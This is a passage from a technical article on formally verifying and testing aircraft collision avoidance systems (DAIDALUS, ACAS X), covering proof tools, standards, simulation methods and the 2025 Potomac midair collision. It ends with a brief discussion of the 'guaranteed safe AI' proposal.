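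The margin causes difficulty when a quantity is often exactly zero. Ferreira's code for the time until closest approach first checks that the square of the relative speed is greater than zero, because it divides by that square. If both aircraft fly at the same speed in the same direction, the square is zero and lies inside the margin, so this function always gives a warning. The complete program avoids the problem by first checking for zero relative velocity and handling that case with separate code that does not need the division.

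### Proving the generated C code

In 2023, Ferreira and colleagues used this method on the DAIDALUS module that defines well clear and detects violations. An earlier study had covered only one core function. To show that the C code matched the PVS algorithm, they also needed Frama-C, a C code analyzer. It compares the code with annotations that state what each function must do and produces mathematical statements. If all of them are true, the code meets its annotations.

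These statements can become very large. Muñoz and Goodloe (2016), in *Software Verification of Safety-Critical Aerospace Systems*, describe an attempt with an older NASA conflict detector and report that even small programs without loops usually produce statements that automatic provers cannot handle. PRECiSA similarly ran out of time when Ferreira gave it the whole well-clear module at once.

Ferreira and colleagues split the detection algorithm into six cases. The ownship may be climbing, descending or holding its altitude relative to the intruder, with zero or nonzero relative horizontal velocity. They proved in PVS that the six cases together give the same answer as the original algorithm. PRECiSA then generated C code for each case, and a short hand-written function selects the right one. PVS checked the statements from Frama-C, although people had to guide those proofs.

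For inputs within the chosen ranges, any answer the C program gives without a warning is the one the PVS algorithm gives with exact numbers. The proof also rules out overflow, which happens when a number becomes too large to store. Ferreira notes that the argument relies on PVS, PRECiSA and Frama-C all working correctly, though each tool would expose some errors in the others.

This C code is new, so the proof does not apply to the Java and C++ programs that NASA distributes. It also covers only part of DAIDALUS:

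| Part of DAIDALUS | PVS proof with exact numbers | Comparison of released code with PVS | C code proved with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-clear definition and detection | Yes | Yes | Yes, in newly generated code |
| Maneuver and recovery bands | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alerting | Yes, for agreement with the bands | Yes | No |
| Allowance for sensor errors | Yes | Not yet in 2018 | No |

The alerting proof is newer than the first DAIDALUS theorems. According to Dutle, it shows that DAIDALUS issues an alert exactly when the bands mark the ownship's current course as a conflict. Ferreira left the floating-point verification of other modules to future work. Dutle's talk presents ReFlow, a tool that generates floating-point C code together with proofs of its error limits. NASA was also working on automatically rewriting formulas to reduce rounding error.

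### DO-365 and its revisions

RTCA published DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid systems, in May 2017, with DAIDALUS as the reference implementation in Appendix G. RTCA revised the standard in March 2020 (DO-365A), March 2021 (DO-365B) and September 2022 (DO-365C, the revision listed as current). NASA describes version 2 of DAIDALUS as a reference implementation of DO-365 and DO-365A, and supplies default settings for DO-365A. A manufacturer working to DO-365C therefore has to check whether those settings still meet the requirements of the newer revision.

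RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022) covers operations en route and near airports, but not small drones flying below 400 ft. It also records that some members of the committee that wrote the original standard doubted that equipment without a separate collision avoidance function would be safe enough, while others questioned whether the well-clear definition was usable. The committee also had no formal safety analysis, which is a systematic assessment of hazards rather than a mathematical proof. The FAA set up a panel to determine which equipment would be sufficient for which operations. The PVS theorems could not be used to determine this, because they take the well-clear thresholds as given.

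### What a manufacturer has to do

A reference implementation is a working example of what the standard requires, and manufacturers do not have to use NASA's code. RTCA recommends compliance with DO-365 as one way to show that equipment works as intended, and leaves any legal requirement to government agencies. The FAA sets minimum standards for equipment through technical standard orders, and TSO-C211 is the order for detect-and-avoid systems.

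A manufacturer that uses DAIDALUS has to build a good deal around it. The library does not filter sensor data or combine reports from several sensors. The surrounding program has to check for invalid values, because the library's functions fail silently when they receive them. The program also has to enter the ownship's position before adding any intruders, because entering that position clears the list of other aircraft.

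The license in NASA's (2016) version 1 repository also excludes any warranty that the software conforms to its specifications or is free of errors. The manufacturer must therefore provide its own evidence, normally under DO-178C, the standard for developing and verifying airborne software.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some reviews and tests if the method is sound and the applicant justifies its assumptions. The DAIDALUS proofs could help show that the algorithms are accurate and meet their requirements, but not that the manufacturer's code follows the algorithms or that the compiled program works on the aircraft's computer. The proof by Ferreira and colleagues covers more of this because it includes C code and rounding, but the applicant would still have to justify relying on the tools and test the program on the aircraft's hardware.

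Dutle lists DO-178C and DO-333 among the standards to which NASA's branch has contributed, but does not present the DAIDALUS proofs as certification evidence. The proofs are in a public library, which makes them easier to use for this purpose because an applicant can inspect the definitions and rerun the proofs.

### DAIDALUS in other software and aircraft

Engineers also use DAIDALUS as a benchmark. Wu (2018), at NASA's Ames Research Center, compared the detect-and-avoid capability of a version of ACAS Xu with that of DAIDALUS. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has published an interface that connects DAIDALUS to the laboratory's encounter simulation.

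Dutle reports that NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command, uses DAIDALUS in Guardian, a detect-and-avoid system already in service. NASA has also built it into DANTi, which assists pilots in crewed aircraft, and into ICAROUS, which controls small drones.

DAIDALUS normally shows the bands to a remote pilot, who chooses a maneuver, but ICAROUS uses them to choose and fly one automatically. Consiglio and colleagues planned to use smaller well-clear thresholds for low, slow flight and to extend the guidance algorithms to small helicopters and fixed-wing drones. The detection theorem holds for any thresholds, but new flight dynamics require new proofs about the guidance.

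ICAROUS may use an unverified optimizer to choose among the permitted maneuvers, for example to save time or return to the planned route. A verified function then checks the choice. If the optimizer finds no solution, ICAROUS can use the verified guidance algorithm to find a maneuver that may be less efficient but meets the same safety conditions.

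## What the proofs assume and what simulation, flight tests and regulators add

Even a program that matches its proved algorithm exactly is only as safe as the assumptions behind the theorem allow. The theorems about ACAS X and DAIDALUS differ in detail, but most of them assume that:

- the system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft
- the pilot follows the guidance within a few seconds
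- no aircraft maneuvers beyond a stated limit
- there is a single intruder, whose own system does not coordinate with the ownship's.

Recorded flights, accidents and simulations provide evidence about each of these.

### Estimated positions and missing signals

Transponders report altitude in fixed steps. In older models the steps are 100 ft, so the reported value can be off by 50 ft even if the altimeter is perfect. Katz and colleagues add that errors in the measured bearing persist from one reading to the next, so averaging several readings does not remove them.

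In the earlier head-on example, CL1500 was safe with an immediate response if the intruder was less than 336 ft above the ownship. An altitude error of 50 ft lowers this limit to 286 ft. If the estimate of the intruder's vertical rate is also wrong by 300 ft/min, the intruder could be another 95 ft higher after 19 seconds, and the limit falls to 191 ft. A proof can allow for such errors, as some of the Coq and DAIDALUS proofs do, but someone has to supply their size.

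ACAS X can also use ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their satellite-derived position and velocity about once a second. ACAS X checks the broadcasts before using them by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder. But an aircraft may not be broadcasting. For its report on a collision over Washington, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined an Army battalion with 25 helicopters. Eight had no recent history of broadcasting, and all eight had a wrong setting in their transponders. ACAS X could still have tracked them by interrogation, but it cannot interrogate a glider or ultralight that has no transponder.

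### Pilots who respond weakly or in the wrong direction

The ACAS X proofs that allow for a delay usually assume that the pilot responds to a first advisory within five seconds, with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. Kuchar and Drumm reported in 2007 that only 13% of pilots in recorded TCAS encounters responded to a climb advisory as promptly and strongly as TCAS assumed. Another 63% maneuvered in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% maneuvered in the opposite direction. Some of the pilots in the last group had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to climb.

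The theorem can easily cover a pilot who responds gently, because the acceleration is a symbol that can take a lower value. Reducing it from g/4 to g/8 in the example lowers the limit for CL1500 only from 336 to 297 ft. But no choice of acceleration covers a pilot who keeps descending after an advisory to climb.

Procedures and training can make the assumption more realistic. According to Katz and colleagues, pilots must prioritize an advisory over a controller's instructions, and controllers must stop giving separation guidance once they learn that a pilot is following one. TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every advisory they issue. An FAA program collects these broadcasts and the tracks of nearby aircraft so engineers can study what happens after an alert.

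### Sudden turns before a collision

Limits on acceleration and turning are hardest to justify for the intruder, whose pilot may not know that the ownship is there. In *Analysis of DAA Alerting and Guidance using reconstructed trajectories* (2022), Theunissen, Schlössels and colleagues reconstructed eight collisions and near-collisions that occurred between 1972 and 2015. They simulated what a system that meets DO-365 would have shown the pilots.

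In two of the near-collisions, at Lelystad in the Netherlands and Front Royal in Virginia, the aircraft held steady courses. The system would have given its first alert more than 100 seconds before the closest approach and a warning with 60 seconds left. But in the 2015 collision of an F-16 and a small Cessna at Moncks Corner, South Carolina, the aircraft were going to pass about one nautical mile apart until roughly 25 seconds before the collision, when the F-16's left turn brought them into conflict. The system would have given only one alert, less than 15 seconds before the collision.

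This late alert is consistent with the detection theorem for DAIDALUS, which assumes that both aircraft fly straight. The theorem about maneuver bands is the relevant one for the F-16's pilot. A display in the F-16 would have marked the left turn as a conflict 83 seconds before the pilot made it, and Theunissen and colleagues think this would probably have prevented the turn. A display in the Cessna would have shown no such band, because the Cessna's maneuvers were not the problem.

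### Coordinated aircraft and several intruders

If both aircraft carry TCAS or ACAS X, the system with the lower transponder address chooses its advisory first. It then sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message, and the second system chooses a compatible advisory. This coordination normally increases the separation, but it also makes the intruder change its vertical rate, so theorems that assume a constant rate no longer apply. The test that Kouskoulas and colleagues verified in Coq covers coordinated aircraft.

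With several intruders, ACAS X looks up the scores for each one separately. It takes the worst score of each advisory and chooses the advisory whose worst score is best. Suppose one intruder is above the ownship and another below, with these invented scores:

| Advisory | Score for the intruder above | Score for the intruder below | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | −90 | −1 | −90 |
| Descend | −1 | −80 | −80 |
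| Level off | −12 | −10 | −12 |

ACAS X would advise the pilot to level off, which is the advisory that Jeannin and colleagues left out of their model.

Part of their work still extends to several intruders. If an advisory passes the original safety test against each intruder separately, it is safe against all of them, because the theorem covers every pilot who complies. The safeable test does not combine in this way, because an advisory might be correctable for one intruder only by a later climb and for another only by a later descent.

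### Generating encounters from radar tracks

Engineers can drop all these assumptions in simulation if the simulated encounters resemble real ones. They generate the encounters from an encounter model, which gives the probabilities of different kinds of flight when two aircraft are near each other. For ACAS X, they updated the older TCAS models with nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

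They first searched the tracks for encounters and extracted quantities such as altitude, speed and vertical rate. They then fitted two Bayesian networks, which represent a joint probability as a product of simpler ones:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{the quantities that } x_i \text{ depends on}).$$

The simulator chooses speed based on altitude because aircraft fly faster higher up. Choosing the two independently would produce airliners at cruising speed just above the ground. One network generates the start of an encounter, and another generates the changes from one moment to the next, so a simulated intruder can turn or level off about as often as real ones did in the recordings.

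Engineers use separate models for different kinds of traffic. If both aircraft are in contact with air traffic control, a controller's instructions may affect both, so one model generates the two flights together. For aircraft flying by sight without such instructions, another model generates each flight independently. For new types of aircraft, engineers may have too little data and have to rely on expert judgment.

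### Calculating a risk ratio

Engineers simulate the same encounters with and without the collision avoidance system and calculate the risk ratio. Suppose that one million encounters contain 2,000 NMACs without the system. With it, 210 of these still happen, and the system causes 40 new ones in encounters that would otherwise have been safe. The risk ratio is

$$\frac{210+40}{2{,}000}=0.125.$$

This matches the eightfold reduction for TCAS on one aircraft. The 62-fold reduction for TCAS on both would leave about 32 NMACs.

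The risk ratio counts both the NMACs that the system failed to prevent and those it caused. The interrupted climb in run 13 is an example of the system causing one. A system can have such faults and still have a low risk ratio if they are rare, so the comparison with the proved regions is useful even when the system performs well on average.

The ratio also does not measure how often encounters happen. At the same risk ratio, an airport with ten times as many encounters has ten times as many NMACs.

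### Rare events

In ordinary simulation, most of the computing time goes into encounters that end safely. Importance sampling generates dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then corrects for this by giving each one a smaller weight. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of encounter $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability with which the simulator generates it, the estimate from $N$ encounters is

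$$\hat P(\text{NMAC})=\frac1N\sum_{x \text{ with an NMAC}}\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

For example, suppose an NMAC is possible only if the intruder turns toward the ownship at the last moment. This happens in one encounter in 10,000, and one such encounter in 100 ends in an NMAC, so the true probability is one in a million. An ordinary simulation of 100,000 encounters would most likely contain no NMAC at all. If the simulator instead generates the late turn in half of the encounters, it will produce about 500 NMACs. Each has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$, and the estimate is

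$$\frac{500\times0.0002}{100{,}000}=10^{-6}.$$

The random error is now about 4.5%. But the engineers had to know already that late turns were the danger. If NMACs also resulted from another behavior that the simulator rarely generated, the estimate would probably be too low. The cross-entropy method reduces this problem by adjusting $q$ over several rounds of simulation toward the encounters that come closest to an NMAC.

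Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely system failure, without estimating the total risk. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the intruder's accelerations or the pilot's delay. It receives a reward for causing an NMAC, and the reward is larger if the disturbances are likely. Suppose one NMAC requires a single event with probability 0.001, and another requires three independent events with probability 0.2 each. The second has probability $0.2^3=0.008$, so the search should favor it even though it requires more events.

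The verification team that checked an early table got more counterexamples than it could interpret, so finding the most likely failures first would have helped. But a stress test that finds no failures may still have missed one.

### What the flight tests found

The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests during development. The pilots had to keep a safe separation throughout, so the tests could not include the most dangerous encounters. Even if the team had chosen the 279 encounters at random and the system had handled all of them correctly, this would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%. The main purpose of the tests was therefore to check the simulation tools against real flights and to collect pilots' opinions of the alerts. The data also revealed several performance problems for the developers to solve.

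Airline pilots later flew with ACAS Xa across the United States for nine months in unscripted traffic. This evaluation led to changes in the tracking software and in the logic for traffic alerts, which warn the pilot about another aircraft before any advisory. No proof had addressed either, because the theorems concern the advisories that follow a traffic alert and take the tracking software's output as given.

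Between tests, the developers tuned the system for 15 months, alternately simulating it and changing its logic. According to the NTSB, FAA studies found that ACAS Xa improves safety by 20% over TCAS and issues 65% fewer alerts. The designers' early simulations had shown a larger gain in safety and a smaller cut in alerts. The tuning may have traded some of the safety gain for fewer alerts, although the FAA studies and the early simulations may have used different encounters.

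### Standards, approval and service

Work on the ACAS Xa standard began in 2013 and ended in 2018 with DO-385, which RTCA has since revised as DO-385A. RTCA develops such standards with its European counterpart, EUROCAE, in committees that include regulators, manufacturers, airlines, and pilots' and controllers' unions. The design team regularly presented its figures for safety and alerts, mostly from simulation. The committees also discussed evaluations by independent groups, and they made decisions by consensus.

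The standard contains the logic itself, written in the programming language Julia, so manufacturers do not have to design their own. The FAA then issued TSO-C219, the technical standard order for such equipment. A manufacturer also needs approval to install the equipment on each type of aircraft.

Jeannin and colleagues describe their verification as integral to the development of ACAS X, but Katz and colleagues do not list a formal proof among the requirements for approval. This is understandable, since the table still contained counterexamples and the committees were comparing its average performance with that of TCAS.

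In January 2026, more than seven years after the standard was finished, the NTSB reported that no ACAS Xa system was in operation. Airlines could not use ACAS Xa in Europe until the rules there changed in March 2025, so Boeing and Airbus had been unwilling to install it. Since March 2022, manufacturers have not been able to certify new TCAS designs in the United States, but they may produce existing ones indefinitely, so airlines do not have to switch. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA require ACAS X on both new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS.

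### The collision over Washington in January 2025

On January 29, 2025, a regional jet approaching Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The jet had TCAS, and the helicopter's transponder was replying to it. About 20 seconds before the collision, the jet's crew heard "traffic, traffic". They had learned not to maneuver in response to this alert alone, and no resolution advisory followed.

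Wagner (2026) explained to the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that TCAS had worked as designed. It suppresses all advisories when an aircraft descends below 900 ft above the ground. Engineers originally set such a limit because aircraft waiting to take off were triggering advisories in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody had changed the limit.

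ACAS Xa has the same limit, so it would not have issued an advisory either. A theorem about which advisories are safe does not help when the system is not allowed to issue any. In the proofs by Jeannin and colleagues, COC counts as safe only if a safe advisory could follow a second later. Below the limit, the system cannot issue one, so COC does not count as safe. Engineers could have found this problem by adding the limit to the model, but they would still have had to weigh the extra protection against unnecessary alerts near the runway.

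MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the encounter for the NTSB with different equipment. Each test consisted of at least 100 runs with different measurement errors:

| Equipment | Reduction in the risk of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| TCAS on the jet, with advisories down to 300 ft | More than 65% |
| ACAS Xa on the jet, with advisories down to 300 ft | More than 90% |
| ACAS Xr on the helicopter and unchanged TCAS on the jet | More than 50% |

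With its current limit, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic alert only about eight seconds earlier. The simulated pilots always followed a first advisory after five seconds and any later one after three, so the results depend on the same kind of assumption as the proofs. They also come from a single encounter, which cannot show how many unnecessary alerts a lower limit would cause elsewhere. The NTSB therefore recommended that the FAA study whether a lower limit is feasible and, if so, require it.

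The main causes were failures in the layers of protection that come before collision avoidance. AVweb reported that the NTSB's board blamed the decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach path without procedures to reduce the risk. Controllers relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid the airplanes. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked much of the message.

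Radar data was enough to reveal this danger without a formal proof. Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded 348 occasions when an airplane came within 500 ft of a helicopter on one of two routes near the airport. The FAA had the data but had not used it to count such encounters.

In November 2026, a task group still found safety gaps in the airspace, including an unresolved conflict over route altitudes, according to AIN's *Task Group* (2026). In December, congressional leaders agreed on a bill that would require ADS-B receivers by 2031 and reviews of helicopter routes (Walsh 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*). The receivers would show pilots nearby traffic but would not lift the limit on advisories. The NTSB had objected to an earlier proposal, the ALERT Act, partly because it required a study of a lower limit but did not require the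 FAA to act on the result.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for general AI systems. The approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For ACAS X, these correspond to the equations of motion, the condition that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs, and KeYmaera X.

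Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof about a model guarantees nothing about the physical world unless the model is accurate. He argues that the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model well enough. He also considers it extraordinarily difficult to measure the starting conditions precisely enough for a proof.

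Collision avoidance is a much easier case because a few equations describe the motion and two distances define an NMAC. But the first proofs for ACAS X left out intruders that level off, and none of the theorems included the altitude limit that mattered over Washington. Both omissions were in the model, so a more powerful prover would not have corrected them.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the world model to include uncertainty and the guarantee to be an upper limit on the probability of harm. DAIDALUS already uses a limited version of this idea for sensor errors. A limit for whole encounters would also depend on the probabilities of different pilot actions, and nine months of radar tracks can provide these only for behavior that occurred often enough to measure. The proposal is therefore most plausible for physical systems whose possible behavior engineers can bound with confidence. Nobody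 has yet shown how to find such bounds for an AI system that acts through people and institutions.
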